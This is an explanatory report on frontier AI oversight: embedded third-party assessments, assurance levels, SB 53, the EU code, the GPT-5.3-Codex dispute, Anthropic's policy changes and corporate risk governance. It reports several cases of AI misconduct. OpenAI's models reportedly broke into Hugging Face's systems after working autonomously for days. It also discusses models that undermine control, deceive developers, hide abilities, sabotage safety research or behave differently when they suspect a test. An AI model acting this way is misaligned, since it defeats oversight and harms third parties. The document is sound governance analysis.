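Goodfire's work differs from the rest because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, compares it to contract work. Goodfire's work may make models safer, but it will give outsiders less assurance than an independent report would.

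Access varies with the assessment. OpenAI says assessors can get some of the resources its researchers use, such as saved versions of models from different points in training, source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with staff. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its team will see the full chain-of-thought of a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, as well as many transcripts from past training and tests, and documents from safety cases. Transluce can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it.

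Records of real use could be especially valuable because of evaluation awareness, since a model doing ordinary work has less reason to think it is in a test. One claim Apollo Research will assess is that models have not tried to undermine control during internal use. Suppose it checked 30,000 randomly chosen sessions of ordinary work and found no attempts. By the rule of three, attempts would probably occur in fewer than one in 10,000 sessions, provided that Apollo could recognise them. This would be better evidence than the same result from 30,000 artificial trials.

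#### Publication

Transluce controls the content of its report, but OpenAI sees it in advance and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which is a serious restriction because the public can't test those models. The unredacted findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

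Apollo Research will publish two reports. Under the terms that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI can't demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. The rule for conversations with employees is stricter. If an employee told an assessor that a monitoring system was off for a week, Apollo Research couldn't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirmed it or the assessors established it independently, perhaps from the system's logs. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo Research could report the refusal and explain how it limited the conclusions.

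Apollo Research and Transluce can both tell readers how restrictions affected their work. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls this right "meta-transparency" and describes it as essential. The right makes it harder for a company to hide a problem by limiting what assessors can see, though it doesn't reveal the missing evidence. Transluce will also list the access it requested and say whether OpenAI granted it.

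#### Conflicts and disputes

OpenAI's rules for the programme include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. Transluce and its staff accept no payment for the pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and office space. This arrangement avoids the direct payment that distorted the factory audits in Gujarat, but Transluce still needs OpenAI's agreement for future access. OpenAI must also approve each member of the Transluce team and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

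If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions, it first raises this with its OpenAI contact. It can then go to OpenAI's executives and the Safety and Security Committee, and can also approach the committee directly. The committee is separate from the staff who run the models, but it belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, so no one outside OpenAI's structure decides the dispute.

#### Is this employee-like access?

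Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seemed to have permission to talk to employees. None could read Slack, the messaging service OpenAI's staff use. Apollo Research has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee not on an approved list.

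OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. The lack of standards is a reasonable excuse for starting small, but the pilot still falls short of Altman's promise. The lack of conversations with other employees matters because, as Von Arx pointed out, employees can tell assessors what the assessors have overlooked. An assessor who can only request particular records must already know which ones to request.

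### Levels of assurance

"Independent audit" can mean anything from a short visit to years of close inspection, and readers need a way to tell which took place. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a paper with 47 co-authors, proposes four AI Assurance Levels to make that distinction. The paper is the founding framework of AVERI, an auditing research institute launched in January 2026 under Miles Brundage, who previously led policy research at OpenAI. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), *Frontier AI Auditing* argues that credible audits depend on deep, secure access to non-public information.

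The levels range from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous verification that would still work if the company tried to deceive its auditors. As the levels rise, auditors see more of the company and rely less on what it tells them.

OpenAI's pilots seem closer to the bottom of this scale. They last weeks or months, cover selected models and questions, and rely on OpenAI to provide the right records. METR's access at Anthropic appears deeper, but Anthropic can still withhold evidence from the public. At the highest level, auditors would need their own way to check that a company's records were complete, such as comparing the computing power it used with the training runs it disclosed.

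A higher level also costs more and exposes more secrets, so it wouldn't make sense for every system. The payroll company's agent may need only a short independent test and a good safety case. Continuous verification is easier to justify for a developer whose models could help build weapons or do most of the developer's research. Transluce and OpenAI plan a broader assessment with deeper access in early 2027, but they have not settled its terms.

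## What changes when a safety policy becomes a legal duty?

Anthropic published its first safety policy in September 2023, when no law required one. A company that broke such a policy risked bad publicity and little else. Since California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, large frontier developers have had to publish a safety framework and follow it, and the state can take them to court if they don't. Companies therefore have a new reason to be careful about what they promise and which document they put it in.

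### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 lists the subjects a framework must cover but leaves the content to the developer (AGORA, a database of AI laws, has the full text). Developers must describe how they decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, how they reduce that risk, how they protect unreleased models from theft, and how they manage the dangers of using their own models internally. The framework must also cover the use of outside assessors, though the law doesn't require developers to use any.

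A developer can change its framework at any time. If the change is material, the developer must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

Large developers have several other duties:

- When they release a new frontier model, they must publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results and the role of any outside evaluators.
- Every three months, or on another schedule they have given the state, they must send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from using their models internally.
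- They must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury.
- They must not punish employees who manage these risks for reporting a serious danger or a violation, and must give them an anonymous way to report it inside the company.

The law defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Three involve death, injury or harm from a catastrophe. The other is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. These definitions can exclude serious events, such as an AI system breaking into another company's computers. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state did not consider the July breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's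 models reportable.

The whistleblower rules are also narrow. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises late amendments that reduced the number of people the rules cover, and a California Legislature analysis confirms that lawmakers removed contractors. "Illusion" is too strong, because employees the rules don't cover can still report violations under the state's general whistleblower law. But removing contractors is hard to defend, since they can see the same dangers as employees.

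A large developer that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on how serious it is. The same limit applies to missing documents, unreported incidents and misleading statements. Only the state's Attorney General can sue. Lawmakers had cut the maximum from $10 million. The current maximum is less than a day's revenue even for the smallest companies that count as large, which have annual revenue of $500 million.

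SB 53 also gives officials no power to stop a dangerous model. The advocacy group ARI argues in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that a national law would need emergency powers for when officials learn that a catastrophe is about to happen.

### What the EU code requires

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. The safety and security chapter of the voluntary Code of Practice sets out one way to meet these requirements.

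*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of laws up to June 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the European rules as broader than any American state's. They cover models trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53, and the AI Office can add smaller models. The risks they address include large-scale manipulation and violations of fundamental rights, which SB 53 leaves out. Signatories must also bring in outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already considered safe or they can't find anyone qualified.

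A signatory has to write a safety framework, assign responsibility for risk within the company and report on each covered model. OpenAI, for example, documents why it considers a model's remaining risk acceptable and which foreseeable changes would undermine that judgement, according to its own account of its compliance. It also considers at least every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating.

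Deadlines for reporting incidents depend on the type of harm. A signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The five-day category is a closer match for the Hugging Face incident than anything in SB 53.

European fines can also be much larger. The maximum is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, which is €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion. The AI Office began enforcing the rules in August with the requests for information described earlier.

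### New York, Illinois and federal law

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It resembles SB 53 but gives developers only 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. Large developers must also register with the state, through a portal that opened on 10 November. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) gives the maximum fine as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A week after the portal opened, the state's Attorney General announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

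Faster reporting won't necessarily tell the public more. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) points out that New York's public records law doesn't apply to the incident reports. California keeps its reports confidential too, although from 2027 it must publish an anonymised summary each year. New York's lawmakers also removed the original bill's whistleblower protections.

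Illinois's SB 315, which also starts in 2027, goes further in one respect by requiring developers to use outside evaluators. California and New York both considered such a requirement and dropped it.

Congress has not passed a frontier AI law. The Trump administration wants a light national law that would override state laws it considers burdensome, and in December 2025 it created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In spring 2026, after Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, the White House considered reviewing the most capable models before release, but its June executive order only set up a voluntary scheme. Anthropic has argued that Congress should override state laws on catastrophic risk only if it replaces them with a rigorous federal system.

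### Two documents at each company

Anthropic and OpenAI each keep a voluntary safety policy and a separate document for complying with the law. Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, becoming the first major developer to explain how it would comply with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). OpenAI published its equivalent, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May 2026.

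| Document | Risks covered | Penalty for breaking it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (voluntary) | Existential threats, the destabilisation of global systems and similar harms | None set by law |
| Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework (legal) | Cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, AI sabotage and loss of control | Up to $1 million per violation in California; EU fines if it also breaches the AI Act |
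| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (voluntary) | Severe risks as OpenAI defines them | None set by law |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework (legal) | Cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, manipulation and loss of control | Up to $1 million per violation in California; EU fines if it also breaches the AI Act |

SB 53 and Anthropic's voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* define catastrophic risk differently, so they can cover different events. To qualify under SB 53, a single incident must cause more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, and it must involve expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. A cyberattack that killed 60 people could qualify under the law but fall short of the existential threats that the policy gives as examples. If AI helped a small group gradually take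 over a country, the policy might apply but the law might not, because there might be no single incident.

Different people control the documents. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the voluntary policy propose changes to it, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic promises to publish each new version by the day it takes effect, which is stricter than the 30 days SB 53 allows. At OpenAI, safety leaders can propose changes to the legal document, but the legal department oversees the process and decides which updates are necessary. OpenAI presents material changes to the Safety and Security Committee and the board of its Irish subsidiary.

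Under SB 53, a company could use its existing policy as its legal framework or write a separate document. Google faces the same choice, because Google DeepMind also has a voluntary policy, the Frontier Safety Framework, and Google has signed the whole EU code.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

A dispute over an OpenAI model in February 2026 shows what can happen when people treat a voluntary policy as law. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes it as the first model OpenAI treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. A High model can remove obstacles to large-scale hacking, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex could do this, but couldn't rule it out because the model had passed the thresholds on all three of the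 company's main hacking tests. OpenAI therefore applied the rating as a precaution.

Under the Preparedness Framework, a High rating in cybersecurity triggers several safeguards, including protection against misalignment when OpenAI uses the model internally on a large scale. This protection is meant to catch a model that deceives its developers, hides its abilities or sabotages safety research.

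The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that the rating alone required this protection. It said OpenAI didn't appear to have put the protection in place before release and had therefore broken its own framework and SB 53. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reports that OpenAI rejected this reading and called the wording "ambiguous". The company said the protection was required only when a High rating came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It had explained this in the system card and said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy.

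Nobody disputed the rating. The disagreement was about whether the rule had a second condition and, if it did, whether the model met it.

OpenAI's position on the wording was weak. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the documents didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project added that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. SB 53 would have made that easy, because OpenAI could have added the autonomy condition to its framework, released the model and published the change with its reasons within 30 days.

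OpenAI also treated uncertainty about the model's abilities differently for hacking and autonomy. For hacking, it assumed a High level of ability because it couldn't rule that out. For autonomy, it relied on the lack of a positive result, though it acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy and used substitute tests. The Midas Project objected that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led public rankings for completing tasks independently. If OpenAI had been as cautious about autonomy as it was about hacking, it might have had to apply the protection even under its own reading.

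SB 53 excuses a misleading statement about compliance if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances, but the law has no such exception for failing to follow a framework. If a court had accepted the Midas Project's reading, OpenAI's sincere belief in its own reading might not have been a defence.

No court decision has settled the question. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating. In July, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Nolan (2026) returned to the dispute in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has…* but reported no enforcement action. The models had reportedly worked on their own for days. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, said they clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were. The incident made OpenAI's February defence much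 harder to apply to its newer models, but it doesn't show that GPT-5.3-Codex had the same long-range autonomy.

### How enforcement changes the meaning of a rule

Engineers often write rules for colleagues who know what the rules are for. Suppose the payroll company has a policy that a second programmer must approve "every change to the pay software", and a programmer corrects a spelling mistake on one of the software's help pages without asking anyone. The programmer's colleagues would probably agree that the rule was meant to prevent mistakes in people's pay. But if a customer's contract made the policy binding, the customer's lawyer could call the correction a breach.

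OpenAI may have read its own rule in a similar way. A model that can hack but can't work independently for long has fewer chances to cause harm without its developers noticing, so an engineer could sensibly think the extra protection unnecessary. But outsiders can't rely on a condition that exists only in the engineers' understanding. If a company can add such a condition after a model has triggered the rule, the published policy gives the public little protection.

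The payroll company could solve its problem by limiting the rule to changes that could affect what someone is paid. The rule would then be clearer and just as protective. Legal pressure can improve a safety policy in the same way, by forcing a company to work out exactly what the policy means.

A legal duty can also push companies towards vaguer promises. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* doesn't repeat the rule that a High rating in cybersecurity triggers protection against misalignment. Instead, OpenAI promises to choose safety measures to suit each model's abilities and use, "as appropriate". A watchdog would find it much harder to show that OpenAI had broken this promise. The timing doesn't prove that the February dispute influenced the wording, and a document meant to satisfy both California and the EU may need to be general.

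Enforcement could also discourage caution. OpenAI gave GPT-5.3-Codex a High rating without being sure the model warranted it, and the rating exposed the company to an accusation of breaking the law. A company in the same position might wait for firmer evidence before applying a rating that brings legal duties. A regulator could reduce this problem by treating precautionary ratings leniently, but SB 53 does not provide for this.

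### Anthropic's change of February 2026

Companies can also weaken their voluntary policies. Until February 2026, Anthropic promised to reduce the risks from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. It committed not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, so it might have had to stop while its competitors carried on. On 24 February, it replaced this policy with one that separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says it can't commit to following those recommendations on its own.

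Anthropic's recommendations for all companies differ most from its own plan when it comes to AI that could replace large teams of top researchers. It recommends that any company with such a system make a strong argument that even a malicious employee with full access couldn't use it to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's own plan includes ambitious security research, complete logs of important AI development work and systematic tests of its models' behaviour. These measures could help a great deal, but Anthropic doesn't guarantee that they will meet the standard it recommends.

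Anthropic justified the change as a response to a collective action problem, in which parties acting separately do worse than they would by cooperating. It argued that if one careful company paused while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development, and the careful company could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

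The argument depends on how much a pause by Anthropic would increase the risk from other companies. Suppose Anthropic's models add 1 percentage point to the yearly chance of a catastrophe. A pause that removed that risk but increased the risk from competitors by 0.3 points would make the world safer by 0.7 points, while one that increased their risk by 2 points would do more harm than good. Anthropic's policy doesn't include an estimate of either figure, so readers can't tell which case is closer to the truth.

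Anthropic retained some promises to delay, but they depend on its competitors. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it promises to delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If all competitors with such models have strong protections, it promises to match them or delay. Both promises require information about other companies that Anthropic admits it will often lack. It also says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases.

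These conditions make the new policy much easier to keep than the old one, but every developer could use the same reasoning and point to the others as its excuse for continuing. A promise to stop regardless of what others do can break this pattern, because it gives competitors and governments a reason to believe that restraint is possible. However, a promise that a company would abandon under pressure isn't worth much, and changing it in advance is more honest than breaking it in a crisis.

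In exchange, Anthropic now requires itself to disclose more, including regular Risk Reports and, in some cases, the outside reviews described earlier. If it justifies continuing mainly by comparing its risks with those of its competitors, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. These rules can reveal a bad decision and make it harder to take, but they don't replace a commitment to stop.

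Collective action problems are a standard argument for regulation, because a law can bind everyone at once. Anthropic also favours regulation. Its policy recommends that outside bodies judge whether each developer's safety arguments are adequate. The company has also called for governments to have the power to block dangerous releases, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*.

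SB 53 doesn't solve the problem, because each developer writes the promises that the law then enforces. A company that promises more may therefore face more legal risk, even if its models are safer. Suppose one developer promises 20 separate safety checks for each model, another promises five, and each check has a 2 per cent chance of going wrong. For each model, the first developer has about a 33 per cent chance of breaking at least one promise, compared with about 10 per cent for the second.

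### Does the split protect ambitious promises or weaken them?

Companies have a good reason to keep what the law requires in one document and their more ambitious commitments in another, where they can experiment without worrying that every missed target will lead to a lawsuit. Anthropic describes its voluntary policy as its view of what best practice should be, even where that goes beyond the law or differs from it.

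A voluntary policy can also cover risks that lawmakers missed. If a developer trained a model that was very good at designing viruses, but used half the computing power needed to fall under California's SB 53, the law wouldn't apply. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework could, because it has no such threshold.

Keeping a voluntary policy separate from the legally required document may also encourage honesty. In its voluntary policy, Anthropic promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks, even if other companies' models are just as dangerous. Company lawyers might resist a promise like that in a document the state could use against the company.

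The disadvantage is that the most demanding promises may end up in documents that nobody can enforce. In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI pledges to "halt further development" of a model that reaches the Critical level, the one above High, until it has specified adequate safeguards. In the *Frontier Governance Framework*, it promises not to release a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable, but it doesn't promise to stop developing it. A promise about release would not prevent an incident like the Hugging Face breach, which happened during internal testing.

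Nolan's two articles suggest that whether a safety commitment is legally binding may depend on which document it appears in. In February, Nolan described OpenAI's safety commitments as legally binding under California law. OpenAI then published its separate legal document. In July, when experts asked whether OpenAI's models had reached the Critical level and triggered the pledge to halt, Nolan called the Preparedness Framework a voluntary commitment.

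Anthropic's case is weaker evidence for this criticism. Anthropic published its compliance framework two months before it dropped its unilateral commitments, so the change affected only its voluntary policy. But SB 53 probably wouldn't have prevented the change even if Anthropic had used a single document for both, since the law lets developers weaken their frameworks as long as they publish the new version and give reasons, which Anthropic did. In December, Anthropic had praised SB 53 for ensuring that companies couldn't abandon their commitments "quietly", which is about all the law can ensure.

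SB 53 still applies to voluntary policies to some extent, because it bans materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, whichever document they appear in. A company that falsely claimed to have halted development could face a penalty, although one that sincerely promised to halt and later changed its mind probably would not. The Attorney General could also argue, more boldly, that a voluntary policy is itself a framework under SB 53. The law defines a framework as documented protocols "to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and both companies' voluntary policies arguably fit that description. SB 53 has no rule for cases where a developer publishes two documents that meet the definition and says that only one of them counts.

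## Who has authority over safety decisions?

A safety policy has little effect unless someone has the authority to decide whether a model is safe enough to release and someone else can challenge that decision. Many large companies divide this authority using the three lines model, and the EU code asks AI developers for something similar.

### The three lines model

The best-known version of the model comes from the Institute of Internal Auditors, a professional body. It gives three groups different duties:

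- The first line runs the business and manages the risks that come with it.
- The second line gives expert advice on those risks, monitors how the business handles them and challenges it where necessary.
- The third line is internal audit, which independently checks all of this work and reports to the board of directors.

The payroll company already works roughly this way. The head of engineering owns the risk that the coding agent will misreport its tests, so engineering is the first line. The compliance officer who keeps the risk register is the second line, and the auditor who sampled 40 code changes is the third. The auditor should report to the board because a chief executive who wanted a quick release might otherwise hide bad results.

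Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, traces the three lines of defense model to around 2000. It spread after the 2007–2008 financial crisis, when regulators began to recommend it to banks. In a 2015 worldwide survey, three-quarters of the internal auditors who knew the model said their organisation followed it. Schuett found no public evidence that large technology companies or AI developers had adopted it, although the large technology companies seemed to have internal auditors.

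The model is popular, but Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk, and only limited evidence for internal audit by itself. For example, in a survey of multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of unaudited ones, but this doesn't show that fewer things went wrong.

Critics say that second-line staff are often too close to the people they should challenge, know less than those people do, and see only what they are shown. Extra layers can also lead everyone to assume someone else is dealing with a problem. Schuett takes these criticisms as reasons to implement the model well, not to abandon it. At an AI developer, the second line's lack of knowledge may be the hardest weakness to fix. A compliance officer can see that a test report is missing, but may not realise that the test was too easy.

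### Where each team fits

Research and product teams belong in the first line, because they create the risks and can change the model. Schuett would make the leader of each research project or product responsible for its risks, and would usually give ultimate responsibility to one senior executive, such as the chief technology officer. If several executives share it, each may feel less responsible.

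Risk management, legal and compliance staff usually belong in the second line, but this depends on their authority. For example, a lawyer who only advises a product team on the EU AI Act is in the second line, but a lawyer responsible for making sure the product complies is doing first-line work.

A security team can have people in both lines. Engineers who run the access controls on an unreleased model are in the first line because they manage a risk directly. Colleagues who write the company's security rules and monitor whether other teams follow them are in the second line.

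Internal auditors have to stay out of these activities to judge them fairly. Outside auditors are even more independent, but Schuett points out that they may lack context, that companies may not want to show them sensitive research, and that their audits usually cover a single point in time.

### When a safety team checks its own work

Technical safety staff are harder to assign to a single line. Suppose a developer's safety team builds a filter that blocks questions about making biological weapons, tests it, and advises the company's leaders on whether the model is safe to release. Building the filter is first-line work, while testing it and advising on release are second-line work, so the team has to report its own failure if the filter is weak.

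Even an honest team can miss its own mistakes. People who overlooked a kind of attack when they built the filter will probably overlook it again when they write the test. Suppose the team tries 1,000 forbidden questions and the filter blocks 995. Other testers then write 1,000 questions of their own. Half are of kinds the team had considered, and the filter again blocks 99.5 per cent of them. The other half use tricks the team never thought of, such as splitting a request across several messages, and the filter blocks only 80 per cent. Overall, the filter misses about 10 per cent of the new questions, compared with 0.5 per cent in the team's own test.

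Having different people build and test a safeguard has a drawback, though. The people who build it often know best where it is weak, and few others have the skills to test it. If a company gave the testing to compliance staff who didn't understand language models, those staff might simply accept the builders' results.

Schuett writes that technical safety teams could do second-line work but rarely see themselves as responsible for risk management. Schuett generally advises against giving them this role and recommends expanding existing risk management teams instead. However, Schuett notes that the existing teams at large technology companies mostly deal with risks to the business, such as lawsuits. These teams would need to hire people who can judge safety research.

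Until they do, dividing the safety staff may be more practical. One group could build safeguards, while another, under a different manager, could try to break them and send its results directly to whoever decides on release. Both groups would still work for the same company, but the first would not have to assess its own safeguards.

### Commitment 8 of the EU code

The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) deals with this division of duties in Commitment 8. According to a summary by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, developers should assign four responsibilities for severe risks:

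- **Oversight:** a committee of the board, or another suitable independent body, oversees how the company manages these risks.
- **Ownership:** named people manage the risks.
- **Support and monitoring:** at least one member of senior management helps the risk owners and monitors their work.
- **Assurance:** someone such as the head of internal audit tells the board whether the company's processes are adequate, with help from outside auditors where appropriate.

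The last three correspond closely to the three lines, and oversight is the board's job. A safety team that both builds and tests a filter would therefore have ownership and monitoring duties.

Under the commitment, the people with these responsibilities should also get enough staff, money, computing power and information. Computing power matters because a risk officer who has to ask the research team for it can't independently repeat that team's tests.

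Developers should promote a healthy risk culture, for example by letting staff challenge decisions, protecting people who report problems, and giving those who assess risks enough independence to be objective. They should also regularly remind employees of the whistleblower policy. An auditor can easily check that the reminders were sent, but will find it much harder to tell whether a junior researcher would dare to object to a release.

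A company can name someone for each of the four responsibilities without becoming much safer. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers that want to follow the code, includes sections on responsibilities, resources and risk culture. However, METR warns that it doesn't believe the template reduces risks to acceptable levels.

### Who decides at three developers

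Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind differ in how clearly they state publicly who makes safety decisions. The table uses Anthropic's policy (July 2026), OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) and legal framework (May 2026), and version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025).

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who recommends | Internal experts, with feedback from other staff | Safety Advisory Group | Not named |
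| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | OpenAI's leadership | An unnamed "appropriate governance function" |
| Who can overrule | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but only in one kind of case | The board's Safety and Security Committee | Not clear |
| Who is told | The board, the Trust and at least 200 employees | The committee; employees can see summaries | Government authorities, in some cases |

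#### Anthropic

Anthropic's experts assess the risks and draft the Risk Report, and other staff look for weak methods and missing evidence. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what the company can develop or deploy. They send their decision, the report and the internal feedback to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The feedback lets directors see objections that the executives rejected.

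The board and the Trust must approve reports that rely heavily on comparisons with competitors. Otherwise, the policy has no procedure for them to reverse the executives' decision, although a board can ultimately replace a chief executive.

Under Anthropic's May 2025 policy, executives had to inform the board and the Trust before a deployment went ahead, according to the Future of Life Institute. Under the current policy, they share their decision promptly after approving a Risk Report, and Anthropic doesn't promise to wait for a response. It also publishes these reports every few months instead of with each new model. If Anthropic decides between reports to use certain powerful models internally, the next report has to reconsider that decision, but by then the company may have been using the models for months.

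Anthropic gives its Responsible Scaling Officer an unusually wide set of duties: proposing changes to the policy, approving models, reviewing major contracts, receiving reports of violations and interpreting unclear rules. In a dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex, the same officer could both interpret the rule and approve the release that depended on it.

Anthropic has some protection against misuse of this position. Employees can report violations anonymously, and they can choose to send a report to an executive who doesn't work under the officer. If a report concerns the officer's own conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member. The board also receives quarterly updates on all reports, whether or not Anthropic found them to be true. But these channels are for violations of the policy, and an officer can make a bad decision without violating it.

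The Trust gained some power in April 2026. Anthropic now has to brief it regularly and get its approval for outside reviewers, so the executives can't choose a sympathetic reviewer on their own.

#### OpenAI

OpenAI separates advice from decisions more clearly. Its Safety Advisory Group, which includes people from different parts of the company, receives one report on what a model can do and another on the planned safeguards. The group advises whether the safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI's leaders can accept or reject that advice, or decide without the group.

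OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can review the leaders' decisions, demand information and, where necessary, reverse a decision. On paper, this is more power than Anthropic's board or Trust has under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. But OpenAI's leaders don't need the committee's approval for every release, so the power is only useful if the committee learns of a problem in time.

The legal framework adds another board, that of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary. OpenAI makes the subsidiary responsible for following the EU code, and its directors oversee severe risks for EU purposes. The framework doesn't explicitly give them the power to stop a release, and as directors of a subsidiary, they may find it difficult to resist the parent company.

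The legal framework refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for details of who governs deployment, so some of OpenAI's most important rules about authority are still in that voluntary policy.

#### Google DeepMind

Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework named three bodies that could review and approve the company's response when a model approached a dangerous level of ability: the AGI Safety Council, the Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. Version 3.0 replaced the names with a general reference to an appropriate governance function.

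The councils may still do the same work, and a company might leave out names to avoid revising a public document after every reorganisation. But readers of version 3.0 can't tell whether safety researchers, lawyers or product executives have the final say, or whether anyone can overrule them.

### SaferAI's study of 12 frameworks

Most developers have published little about independent checks on their safety decisions. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a SaferAI study by Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework scored zero on a criterion it didn't mention and up to 100 per cent for a complete and detailed commitment, with firm wording such as "we will" scoring higher than "we may consider".

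Overall scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. OpenAI scored 33 per cent and Google DeepMind 20 per cent. A company that adopted the best commitment among the 12 companies on each criterion would have scored 54 per cent.

Governance had the most room for improvement. The median score was 20 per cent, and a developer that copied the best commitments would have scored 75 per cent. Stelling and colleagues suggest that AI developers could adopt governance methods that already exist in banking, nuclear power and aviation. Methods for measuring the risks of frontier AI may still need inventing.

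The median score was zero for each of three roles that matter most for independent checks:

- **An executive risk officer:** eight companies scored zero. Anthropic scored highest, with 75 per cent, for its Responsible Scaling Officer, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the officer was supposed to make decisions or challenge them.
- **A central risk function, which coordinates all of a company's AI risk management:** nine scored zero. NVIDIA scored highest, with 50 per cent.
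- **Internal audit of AI risks:** seven scored zero, including OpenAI. Microsoft scored highest, with 50 per cent, but it wasn't clear whether its auditors would examine AI risks or only check that staff followed procedures.

In contrast, ten of the 12 companies scored at least 50 per cent for explaining how they decide whether to develop or release a model. Most had therefore explained how they would decide without showing that anyone independent would check the decision.

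These scores rate companies' documents, not their practices. OpenAI could have internal auditors who examine AI risks without mentioning them in its framework. A company can also break a promise that earned it points. xAI, for example, had committed to share evaluation results but released Grok 4 without the usual safety documentation. The study also gave credit for having a process, regardless of its quality, so a company could score well for hiring auditors who knew little about AI.

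Focusing on written commitments can change how companies rank. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21 per cent, just above Google DeepMind. AI Lab Watch, which covered a broader range of safety practices, gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5 per cent.

SaferAI also disclosed a conflict of interest. It had helped the Emirati company G42 write its framework, and G42 came third overall and second on governance. Stelling and colleagues published the reasoning behind all 780 scores, so readers can check whether G42 deserved its scores.

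Anthropic's score of 34 per cent is out of date because the study assessed its policy of May 2025, which the company rewrote in February 2026 and has amended four times since. The new powers of the Long-Term Benefit Trust might raise Anthropic's score for oversight, but the company also dropped its unilateral commitment to pause, which would probably lower its score on that criterion.

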